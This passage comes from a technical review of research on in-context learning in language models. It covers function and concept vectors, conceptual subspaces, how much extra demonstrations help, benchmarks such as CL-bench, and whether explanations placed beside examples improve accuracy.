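The weight wᵢ measures how much the demonstration in position i contributes to the sum. The team fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts rather than a separate set to each prompt. The sum still pointed in almost the same direction as the real vector, with a mean cosine of at least 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also accounted for most of the variation between vectors, with a mean R² of at least 0.875. When the team added the reconstructed vector to a prompt without demonstrations, it had most of the effect of the real one.

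This result was not guaranteed. Although a head's output is always a weighted sum of its inputs, the weights depend on the whole prompt, so hiding the other demonstrations could have changed the output completely.

Some demonstrations say more about the task than others. Here is a prompt of the kind that Wang and colleagues used to test whether models notice:

```
let → let
set → set
make → made
swim →
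```

The first two lines fit both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word". Only "make → made" rules out repetition. In one test, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous like this one, so they would have received 30% of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations if it had been split evenly. They received 61% when the network ran normally, but only 32% when the team prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information. Most of the extra attention therefore came from comparing the demonstrations with one another.

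The question had less effect on how attention was divided among the demonstrations. An attention head weights each demonstration by matching a vector at the current position against vectors at earlier positions. When the team computed the current position's vector from unrelated demonstrations, attention moved back towards the ambiguous pairs. Changing the question mostly altered the total attention the demonstrations received. Tasks about capital letters were an exception, because the question itself helped to show what the task was.

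The shift in attention also made the function vectors better at getting the model to perform the task. The shift resembles the Bayesian weighting in the hotel example, where pairs that fit both concepts get no weight. Multiplying the odds from each demonstration is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a weighted sum is a natural way for a network to approximate the calculation. But many other rules also add up contributions, and the experiment doesn't show that the network computes probabilities of concepts.

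On ordinary prompts, where every demonstration was unambiguous, position mattered most, and later demonstrations received more attention. This may help explain why Kossen and colleagues found that models favour the later of two conflicting labelling rules.

### A concept or a format

If a function vector represented the concept "opposite", it should be the same whether the prompt asks for antonyms in English, in French or as a multiple-choice question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, made this requirement exact. A representation f of a concept is invariant if

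f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every prompt x that expresses the concept and every change t that preserves it, such as a change of language.

The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on antonyms, categories and translation. With open questions, function vectors for the same concept were similar in both languages. With multiple choice, the vectors for antonyms and categories resembled each other and had little in common with the vectors for open questions. This is compatible with the earlier success in ordinary sentences, because the model still had to produce a word there, whereas it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter. A vector that makes the model answer correctly probably has to contain the form of the answer.

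The team then searched for heads that did track the concept. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and checked whether pairs with the same concept were the most similar. They added up the outputs of the three best heads and called the sum a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, so they were nearly but not fully invariant. Some vectors represented the correct concept even when the model's answer was wrong, so a model can evidently represent a concept and fail to use it.

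No head scored above 0.16 on the concepts "previous" and "next", compared with a maximum of 0.75 on the verbal concepts. The larger model still answered 98% of questions about familiar lists such as weekdays correctly, which suggests that it had learned each list separately. With letter strings, where "abc" becomes "abd" and the model has to change another string in the same way, accuracy was 35% for the normal alphabet, 10% after the mildest shuffle and zero after the heaviest. There were only 20 prompts per alphabet, so 35% is seven correct answers and 10% is two. The analysis would also have missed a nonlinear representation. Even so, "previous" and "next" are opposites in the same way as "left" and "right", so this result counts against premise 1.

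A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), extended the comparison to seven verbal concepts and four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles to each other across question formats. In every model, the top five heads for one kind of vector included none of the top five for the other.

To compare what the vectors do, the team mixed antonyms and French translations in one prompt and then asked about a word such as "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French "sale" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows, in percentage points, which continuations rose most in probability when the team added an antonym vector.

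| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (starts of French words) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors kept the language or layout of the prompts they came from, while the concept vectors always favoured the English antonym. This result covers only a single word, and concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format. In the 2025 study, both kinds of vector barely worked when they came from multiple-choice prompts. The follow-up chose the best strength and number of heads for each model, which may account for some of its improvement over the earlier results.

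Concept vectors also had almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations. In the 2025 study, adding one to such a prompt gave Llama 3.1 70B an accuracy of 2%, compared with 58% for a function vector. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a concept vector can strengthen a task already in the prompt but cannot introduce one. They leave open whether the concept heads detect a relation that the function-vector heads then apply, or are a backup that the model rarely uses.

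Models may hold abstract concepts but use them only as a backup, answering mostly with something tied to the format. That would fit the findings of Suresh and colleagues, whose models seemed to organise the same concepts differently when the task changed.

### A conceptual subspace that predictions depend on

Looking for individual heads may be too narrow, because many heads could contribute to one representation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the residual stream as a whole in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They reused the task from their earlier work, naming objects from descriptions, and reported their main results for Llama 3.1 70B.

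At each layer, the model's state is a vector of 8,192 numbers. The team looked for directions along which the objects kept the same arrangement from one layer to the next. They found 1,180 such directions from about the middle of the network almost to the end. Together, these directions form what they call a conceptual subspace. As in the earlier study, the relations among the objects became more alike across different sets of demonstrations as the sets grew.

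A stable pattern could still be a by-product that the model never uses. Xu and colleagues therefore applied causal mediation to the subspace. They corrupted one part of the prompt, restored only the component of the state that lies in the subspace, and calculated how much of the loss this undid:

(log P restored − log P corrupted) / (log P original − log P corrupted),

where P is the probability of the right word. At the best layer, restoring the subspace undid 91% of the loss when the descriptions in the demonstrations were wrong, 88% when their labels were wrong, and 98% when the question was wrong. Random subspaces of the same size did much less.

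Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers lowered the log probability of the right word by more than 1, which cuts its probability to about a third or less. Keeping only the subspace barely changed performance until the last layers. Removing the subspace never completely stopped the model from finding the answer, and it did less damage when the prompt had more demonstrations. The model must have other ways to reach the answer, and extra demonstrations may strengthen them.

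These results alone don't show that the relations matter. By the middle of the network, the state may already contain the answer, and restoring the answer would restore the prediction. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because the team's method favours directions in which the states vary a lot. A better control would be a subspace in which the states vary just as much but the objects are arranged differently.

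A further experiment comes closer to testing the relations. The team took the difference between the model's states for two objects, such as "moon" and "raisin", under one set of demonstrations. They rotated this difference to fit a second set, using a transformation fitted to other objects. They then added it to the state for "raisin" under the second set to see whether the model would now say "moon". The transformation keeps all distances the same, so it can only work if the objects have nearly the same relations in both contexts.

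Using a difference from another context worked almost as well as using one from the same context. The log odds between the two words shifted by about 17, enough to turn near certainty of one into near certainty of the other. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on relations that persist when the demonstrations change. But all the contexts used the same task and format, so the result doesn't show that the relations would persist under the change to multiple choice that altered the function vectors.

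The team found the same overall pattern in four other tasks, including antonyms and capitals. Smaller models relied less on the subspace. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, random subspaces often had at least as much effect as the conceptual one.

### What this adds to premise 1

The behavioural tests on untaught concepts gave weak support to premise 1, partly because a model can reach the right answer without using relations. The subspace experiments add some evidence that the model does use them, since changing the represented relations changes the answer. They don't test the whole premise, because the model already knew every object it had to name, and no prompt taught it one concept and then asked about a related one.

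Combining function vectors comes nearer to that. Todd and colleagues took GPT-J's vectors for three tasks on lists and calculated a vector for a fourth:

capital of the last country = copy the last item + capital of the first country − copy the first item.

The new vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, although no prompt had demonstrated the task. Ten demonstrations of the task gave it only 32% of the time. So relations between tasks can sometimes be used to make a model perform a task it hasn't seen. But the same arithmetic gave the right answer 7% of the time for antonyms and 6% for French translation, well below what demonstrations achieved, and the researchers did the arithmetic rather than the model.

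In all these experiments, the conceptual structure consists of relations the model learned in pretraining, such as "opposite" and "capital of", and the examples select which one it applies. Without demonstrations or an injected vector, GPT-J almost never gave an antonym, even though it had learned many. Because the model needs both conceptual structure and examples to give such an answer, it makes little sense to ask which contributes more. A better question for someone writing a prompt is whether anything else could select the relation as well as examples do.

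An explanation might also lead a model to represent a task, but perhaps not in the same way as input-label pairs do. According to Opiełka and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that different ways of prompting a task produce different causal representations of it. If an explanation and the pairs produce partly separate representations, a model could benefit from having both.

The evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and conceptual representations were clearer in the larger ones. Current frontier models may therefore rely on them more, but these experiments can't confirm it. The tasks are also very simple. Nearly all of them turn one word or short phrase into another, and Hendel and colleagues allowed only single-token answers. Relations such as "capital of" are also very common in training data. None of these studies tested whether a single vector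 could represent a less familiar rule, such as a hotel's rule that a message is urgent if delay would do harm or if it mentions noise.

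## How much further examples help, and where they stop

If demonstrations mainly select a relation that the model has already learned, those beyond the first few should add little. Min and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2022, with performance levelling off after about eight demonstrations. Since then, models have become good at many of the same tasks without any demonstrations, and prompts can now hold thousands of them.

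### Four demonstrations in recent models

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B on five classification tasks, with no demonstrations and with four. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, when the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Task (number of labels) | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, four | Qwen3-8B, none | Qwen3-8B, four |
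|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| Question types (6) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| Film review sentiment (2) | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
| Irony in tweets (2) | 85.9 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 60.7 |
| Sarcasm in tweets (2) | 75.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 42.3 |

Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's gains as mostly 1–3%. These are relative increases, and the examples they give, such as a rise from 86.7 to 88.1 on news topics, come from prompts in which the model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gained between 0.7 and 1.0 points on every task. On news topics and question types, this gain was not much larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs.

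A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, so it helps to look at the share of errors removed as well. The four demonstrations removed about 27% of GPT-5.2's errors on film reviews, but only 6% to 9% on the other tasks. The model still got about one tweet in six wrong on sarcasm, so it had plenty of room to improve there.

The prompt without demonstrations already listed the permitted labels and fixed the form of the answer, so whatever the demonstrations added must have come mostly from their texts or from the input-label mapping. They added very little for GPT-5.2. Premise 2 therefore holds for a strong model on familiar tasks like these.

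Qwen3-8B gained far more on irony and sarcasm, but from a very low start. On the sarcasm test, it got 32% right without demonstrations and 44% with four, both worse than chance. It probably gave one of the two labels far too often, and the demonstrations partly corrected this. Repeating the test with random labels would have shown how much of the gain depended on the input-label mapping, but Guo and colleagues did not do this.

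Qwen3-8B lost 3.5 points on question types. That task has six labels, so four demonstrations leave out at least two. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model may have fitted the examples too closely, which would match Liu's finding that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list. But the same model gained 10 points on this task when it reasoned first, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation.

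### From one demonstration to fifteen

A test with four demonstrations can't show where the gains stop. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 15 demonstrations. On three datasets, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or whether a sentence answers a question. For each number of demonstrations, the results were averaged over ten random sets.

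| Model | F1 with no demonstrations | Gain with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | 41–67 | 15–33 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32–62 | 6–24 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63–78 | 5–8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 69–84 | 0–3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80–89 | 1–2 points |

The models that did worst without demonstrations gained the most from them. The gains are somewhat exaggerated, because Dikaios and colleagues picked the best setting for each model and dataset after seeing the results. This matters most for Mistral and Gemma, where a gain of one point could be partly luck.

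Dikaios and colleagues conclude that a few representative examples usually do as well as more. Their own results only partly support this. In 7 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best score came from 10 or 15 examples. But the scores of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3.1 changed little with the number of examples.

Testing only a few demonstrations can be misleading. On the dataset with three labels, Phi-4 Mini gave nearly every case the same label when the prompt had up to five demonstrations, so someone who tried only four would have concluded that examples hurt performance. With 15 demonstrations, it scored 81, compared with 51 with none.

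These models partly learned how often to use each label. Dikaios and colleagues measured the share of a model's answers that would have to change for its mix of labels to match the true one. On science questions, this share fell for Phi-4 Mini from 36% without demonstrations to 18% with a single demonstration labelled "entails". A demonstration with the other label barely helped. A single demonstration gives almost no information about the rule, so the improvement probably came from making the model more likely to answer "entails".

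### Hundreds of demonstrations

The main evidence against such a low ceiling comes from many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds of demonstrations or more in a prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tested it systematically in 2024 and, according to *AdapShot* (2026), found substantial improvements. Their tasks included both language and non-language problems, as de Wynter notes, though their main results came from a single model. *AdapShot* also reports that Bertsch and colleagues found continued gains in 2025, particularly on tasks with many labels, and that the order of the demonstrations mattered less in long prompts.

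Further examples should help most on tasks with many labels. The party platforms that Mishra and colleagues used have 49 labels, so a prompt needs 49 demonstrations to show each label once, and several times as many to show the boundaries between them.

*AdapShot* also describes how Zou and colleagues (2025) divided tasks into those where a model needs only the demonstrations most similar to the new input and those where it has to combine all of them. Models could handle 64,000 tokens of demonstrations in the first group, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens in the second. Models may therefore use hundreds of demonstrations largely as cases to look up. This would fit Mishra and colleagues' finding that a simple program achieved most of the improvement by copying the labels of the nearest texts.

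A model that answers by looking up similar examples still depends on how inputs are paired with labels, because wrong labels would produce wrong answers. Gains that continue over hundreds of pairs therefore count against premise 2. But they don't show that the model has worked out a rule, and a model that relies on similar examples may do badly on a case unlike any of them.

Adding demonstrations also does not always improve results. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found that the best result may not come from the prompt with the most demonstrations. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a sharper decline on reasoning problems, where extra demonstrations helped at first but then pushed accuracy below that of a prompt with none. Padding the prompt had the same effect, so length alone can reduce accuracy.

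In the same study, replacing random demonstrations with similar ones retrieved from the training problems lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. This drop isn't typical, because it comes from settings where accuracy was already lower with demonstrations than without them. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite, that similar demonstrations helped and random ones hurt. The tasks probably explain the difference, since two similar reports of a protest usually deserve the same label, while two similar mathematics problems can have quite different answers. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) also finds similarity a poor guide for choosing demonstrations of reasoning.

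Long prompts also cost more. A demonstration in the hotel prompt takes perhaps 15 tokens, so a thousand would take 15,000. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, they would add 15 cents to the cost of sorting each message, before any discount for reusing the same text. That would be hard to justify for a distinction as familiar as urgency.

### Learning an exact rule from up to a hundred demonstrations

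On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell how much of a model's performance comes from the input-label pairs and how much from pretraining. De Wynter reduced this problem by using nine artificial tasks with exact rules, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros. The inputs contained as little natural language as possible.

The experiment also had a strict definition of learning, which comes from computational learning theory. Let f be the model together with its prompt, and let error(f, E) be the share of a set of cases E that it gets wrong. The model has learned the task if

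Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

whatever distribution the cases in E come from. Here ε is the error rate allowed and 1 − δ is the required probability of staying within it, with both ε and δ below 1/2. Under this definition, a model that learned from a hotel's summer messages would also have to sort its winter messages correctly.

De Wynter gave four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, between 0 and 100 demonstrations. Some prompts had only input-label pairs, and others added an instruction. De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the cases to detect memorised answers, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score 95%. The table shows the best average across models for each task and the number of demonstrations that produced it. A few averages leave out models whose context window was too small for the prompt.

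| Task | Best average accuracy | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 50 |
| Check a path that must visit each point of a graph once | 89% | 100 |
| Check the final balance of a vending machine | 81% | 10 |
| Check for an even number of zeros | 80% | 100 |
| Check moves that should join two parts of a maze route | 77% | 100 |
| Check the result of operations on a stack | 73% | 50 |
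| Check a complete route through a maze | 63% | 50 |
| Check whether one string is the reverse of another | 61% | 100 |
| Calculate the final balance of a vending machine | 16% | 5 |

All the tasks except the last have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50% on them. Scores were highest with 50 or 100 demonstrations on seven of the nine tasks, so the low limit on how many demonstrations help disappears when the rule is unfamiliar.

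The task of joining two parts of a maze route gives the clearest comparison. With two example pairs and no instruction, the models averaged 9%. With 100 pairs and no instruction, they averaged 77%, the best result of any prompt for that task. The question was yes-or-no, so a score of 9% means that most answers were in the wrong form, which de Wynter counted as wrong. Much of the rise therefore came from learning the format, as premise 2 predicts. But learning the format alone can't take a model from guessing to 77%, so the models must also have learned something about the task from the pairs.

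GPT-4o's average accuracy was higher when every demonstration had the negative label than when the labels were mixed. Negative examples alone can't show where positive cases begin, so some of the benefit in these tests must have come from something other than the mapping from inputs to labels, perhaps the inputs themselves or the instruction. Liu found the opposite in smaller models, which tended to repeat the only label they saw.

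De Wynter's instructions also bear on premise 3. With few or no demonstrations, models did badly when the instruction was made of random words. With many demonstrations, they did almost as well with random words as with a meaningful instruction. Adding a formal definition of the rule to an ordinary description made almost no difference, with average accuracy at about 53% either way. These averages are close to guessing and cover prompts of every size, so they could hide a benefit on particular tasks, but they give no sign that stating a rule more exactly made these models better at following it.

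### When new cases differ from the examples

De Wynter tested each prompt on cases like the demonstrations and on four sets that were progressively less like them, for instance with mazes of a different size. Accuracy fell as the difference grew. A line fitted to the results had an average slope of −0.4 for prompts with only input-label pairs, and −1.4 for prompts that made the model write out its reasoning. Prompts with reasoning were the most accurate on familiar cases in four tasks, but they were often the least reliable on unfamiliar ones.

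De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. For bare pairs, the evidence of brittleness is limited. Accuracy fell only slightly on shifted cases, but it started near the level of guessing and so couldn't fall far. Conventional methods such as decision trees also got worse on shifted cases in every task where de Wynter tried them, except counting zeros. These methods beat the language models' average performance in half the tasks, but they had 2,000 training cases, while the language models were given at most 100.

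Differences between related tasks are stronger evidence against a general ability to learn from examples. Finding a pattern in a string and checking a route through a maze can both be done with a simple procedure that reads the input once and tracks a fixed number of states, yet the models averaged 94% on the pattern task and 63% on the maze task. Someone who tested a prompt on one would learn little about how it would do on the other.

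Many current models reason at length by default, but none of the four in the experiment does. De Wynter expects such models to score higher but remain brittle on shifted cases, which the experiment doesn't test.

### New knowledge written out in the prompt

If input-label pairs teach an unfamiliar rule slowly, it seems natural to state the rule instead. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with CL-bench, which has 500 long texts containing new knowledge and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. They regard ordinary in-context learning as mainly a way to pick up formats and shallow patterns, which is close to premise 2, and wanted to measure whether models could learn something more substantial.

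Experts spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. They invented material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered existing facts, or used specialised knowledge that was unlikely to be in a model's training data. The prompt contained everything needed for each task. Without the text, the model that Dou and colleagues tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so its existing knowledge was rarely enough.

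With the text, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

| What the text provides | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as a new financial instrument | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| A system of rules, such as a game or programming language | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| A procedure, such as a product manual | 18.5% | 23.8% |
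| Data or a simulated environment | 11.8% | 18.1% |

These figures might look better under a different scoring method. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses any one of them counts as a failure. If a model met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a task of that size only about 17% of the time. A model could therefore score low even if it had learned most of what the text taught.

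Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last category to the difficulty of inferring laws from data, which the other three categories don't require. That would be relevant to input-label pairs, since a model has to infer the rule from them too. But the category combines different kinds of task. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those with observational data. Most models solved fewer than 11% of the tasks in simulated environments. Texts in this category were also the longest on average, and all the models did worse as the input grew longer. The 11.8% is therefore weak evidence that inferring a law is harder than applying a stated one.

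The other three categories matter more for premise 3. Their texts state the knowledge, rules or procedure outright, and the models still failed more than four-fifths of the tasks. In one example, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and told the model to use a nonexistent function to skip the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its safe alternative left out the documented request for airspace, the drone's number and the destination. It met two of the four requirements.

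Dou and colleagues found that models ignored relevant parts of the text in 55% to 66% of their failures, and misapplied something from it in 60% to 66%. The two often occurred together. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Wu and colleagues had found the same problem on a small scale, when GPT-4 could repeat the directions of an altered compass but rarely used them correctly.

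CL-bench is evidence against expecting a written rule to be enough by itself, but it is a much harder test than the hotel prompt. Its inputs average more than 10,000 tokens, about the length of a short staff manual, whereas each hotel explanation is a single sentence about harm from delay. The benchmark also doesn't compare explanations with examples, so we can't tell whether a model that misses a safety step in a manual would have included it after seeing one completed request, or would have copied the request's details and missed a different step.

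Newer models seem to learn more from their context. In *Hy3 preview*, Tencent, which developed CL-bench with Fudan University, reports "solid gains" in context learning for its own later model. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* provides stronger evidence. Ou had models play a board game ten times, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. A model playing a game sees the results of its own choices, unlike a model given a list of labelled examples, so Ou's finding doesn't show that extra input-label pairs have become more useful. But it does make the CL-bench scores from 2025 a poor guide to what the best models can now learn from a prompt.

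## Explanations placed beside examples in the prompt

The texts in CL-bench stated their rules outright, and models still broke them. Premise 3 is only that an explanation supplies what input-label pairs leave out. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same examples with and without explanations. The results vary a lot, partly because papers use "explanation" for three different things.

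### Three kinds of explanation

The message about the lift can serve as a demonstration. Here it is with a reason for its label:

```
Message: Can somebody let us out of the lift?
Label: urgent
Why: People stuck in a lift may panic or fall ill.
```

Here it is with a general rule:

```
A message is urgent if someone or something may come to harm
before staff respond, however calmly the guest writes.

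Message: Can somebody let us out of the lift?
Label: urgent
```

And here it is with worked reasoning:

```
Message: Can somebody let us out of the lift?
Reasoning: The guests cannot get out of the lift by themselves.
Only staff can free them. They may panic or fall ill while they
wait, so delay could do harm.
Label: urgent
```

The reason covers only the message about the stuck lift. If the next guest reports smoke in the corridor, the model has to work out what the two problems have in common. The rule covers both messages, but the model has to recognise that it applies. The worked reasoning shows a way of reaching the label.

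Worked reasoning also leads the model to write a text z of its own between the new input x and the label y. If D stands for the demonstrations, the probability of a label is

P(y | D, x) = Σ P(z | D, x) × P(y | D, x, z), summed over every possible z.

In practice the model usually writes one z and then gives a label. An instruction to think step by step also makes a model do this even without demonstrations. To find out what the demonstrations contribute, researchers need to compare them with that instruction.

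### Early results

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, so the solution adds 5 and 6 before giving the answer, 11. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models solved more than twice as many problems when the examples included worked solutions as when they gave only final answers. Worked solutions didn't help models with far fewer than 100 billion weights, and they helped little or not at all on single-step problems.

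The team then moved the reasoning in the demonstrations to after the answer, where the hotel prompt has its reasons. The models did about as well as with no reasoning at all. They had read the same solutions but had to answer before writing any steps of their own, so on these problems reading an explanation helped very little, and the benefit must have come from writing the steps. Filling the space before the answer with a row of dots didn't help either.

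In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett tested explanations placed before and after the answer, using four models and three datasets that depend on understanding a text. Explanations placed after the answer raised accuracy by less than one point on average and lowered it in seven of the 12 pairings of model and dataset. When the explanation came first, the effect ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 15. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest model, gained on all three datasets, by 5 to 15 points. OpenAI had not said how it differed from the earlier models, so Ye and Durrett hesitated to draw scientific conclusions from its results.

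The models' own explanations were often false. On artificial questions about who knows whom, 27% of the explanations that InstructGPT wrote before answering didn't match the facts in the passage.

### Explanations from people and from models

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ran a broader comparison with GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Mistral 7B. Every few-shot prompt had six demonstrations, chosen from questions that the model had got wrong without any. The explanations came from three sources:

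- **People.** Only two of the six datasets included human explanations.
- **The model being tested.** It wrote a three-step explanation of the correct answer.
- **Another model.** GPT-4o mini or o3-mini saw each question with its correct answer and wrote a short explanation.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and five runs. The last column is for prompts that told the model to reason step by step but had no demonstrations.

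| Task | Pairs only | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o mini's | o3-mini's | Told to reason, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Which of two statements is sarcastic | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| Whether a Boolean expression is true | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
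| What a typical person would call the cause | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K word problems | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often improve accuracy on classification, which here means every task except GSM8K. GPT-4o mini's explanations raised average accuracy on four of the five classification tasks, by more than 20 points on sarcasm and Boolean expressions and by about three points or less on the other two. Human explanations lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by nearly two points and made almost no difference on the other task that had them.

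The poor results on judging whether one sentence follows from another may reflect how the team asked for the explanations. It told GPT-4o mini and o3-mini not to hint at the label. One pair of sentences had the label "neutral", meaning the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second. GPT-4o mini wrote only that the man in the sentence had dressed for cooler weather. A model can't learn from this why the pair is neutral. The human-written explanation was no better, since its reason was that the two descriptions meant the same thing, which supports a different label.

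On GSM8K, most of the average gain came from one model. GPT-4o mini's explanations raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 71.8% to 87.1% and Mistral's from 45.5% to 51.1%, but slightly lowered that of the other two models. All four did better when the prompt simply told them to reason. The prompts without explanations may also have contained some reasoning because, as Wei and colleagues noted, GSM8K's solutions include their steps. That would help explain why six examples without added explanations raised average accuracy from 24.6% to 72.4%.

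### Whether the models needed the explanations or only the reasoning

The prompts with explanations also told the model to write its own explanation, usually before answering. The gain over pairs without explanations could therefore come from the model's own writing, as it did in the arithmetic experiments of 2022. The results for individual models help to separate this effect from that of the explanations in the prompt. This table covers the two tasks with large gains and uses GPT-4o mini's explanations.

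| Task and model | Pairs only | Told to reason, no pairs | Pairs with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean, GPT-4o mini | 74.8 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Boolean, Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Boolean, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 82.6 | 92.6 |
| Boolean, Mistral 7B | 59.0 | 44.9 | 73.0 |
| Sarcasm, GPT-4o mini | 60.9 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Sarcasm, Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 89.7 | 86.3 |
| Sarcasm, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 70.9 | 78.3 |
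| Sarcasm, Mistral 7B | 46.4 | 58.5 | 75.1 |

For GPT-4o mini and Llama 70B, telling the model to reason produced the whole gain. Six explained demonstrations added at most 0.2 points, and o3-mini's explanations added no more than about four. The two smaller models scored 7 to 28 points higher with the explained demonstrations than with the instruction alone. The input-label pairs could account for some of that difference, because the instruction-only prompts had none. Dhaini and colleagues did not include a prompt with bare pairs and an instruction to reason, which would settle this.

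The order of answer and explanation may also be why the models' own explanations did worse than those from other sources, since a model that answers first can't use the reasoning it writes afterwards. When the prompt contained explanations from people or another model, the instruction was to explain and then answer. When it contained the model's own, the instruction was to answer first, although the demonstrations put the explanation first. In the examples the paper prints, Llama 70B answered a commonsense question before explaining it, while Llama 8B explained a Boolean expression before answering.

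### How much of the gain comes from the content

To test whether the explanations' content mattered, Dhaini and colleagues kept six pairs fixed and gave each one a random explanation from the same dataset. They chose the pairs for which the model's own explanations scored highest on a measure of faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. With the models' own explanations, choosing pairs this way had raised accuracy by only about one point on average. A second measure of faithfulness gave a different result from the first for about half of the explanations.

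The table shows average accuracy with no explanations, with the right ones and with swapped ones. The swapped figures come from subtracting the drops the paper reports.

| Task | None | GPT-4o mini's, matching | GPT-4o mini's, swapped | o3-mini's, matching | o3-mini's, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 59.3 |
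| Sarcasm | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Boolean expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Causes | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 65.8 |

On sarcasm, explanations swapped between examples kept 70% to 81% of the gain over input-label pairs alone, so most of the gain did not depend on matching each explanation to its example. Some of it may have come from what the explanations said about sarcasm in general, such as that a speaker means the opposite of the literal words.

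The team also paired examples with explanations from a different task. It attached explanations of sarcasm to Boolean expressions, so "False or (not False) and False", for example, came with a remark about a sports league's inconsistent punishments. About half of the gain over bare pairs remained, as it did when sarcasm examples came with explanations of Boolean expressions. These explanations contained nothing relevant to the task, so they probably helped by showing the model that it should write an explanation before it answered.

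The content of the explanations still affected the answers. On Boolean expressions, swapping GPT-4o mini's explanations removed nearly all of the gain, a worse result than attaching explanations of sarcasm. A swapped explanation from the same task can contradict its label. In one printed prompt, an explanation concludes that an expression is true, but the answer given beside it is "false". An explanation of sarcasm is irrelevant but doesn't teach the model to ignore its own conclusion. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, matching explanations hardly changed accuracy, but swapped ones lowered it to about 14 to 16 points below the score with no explanations.

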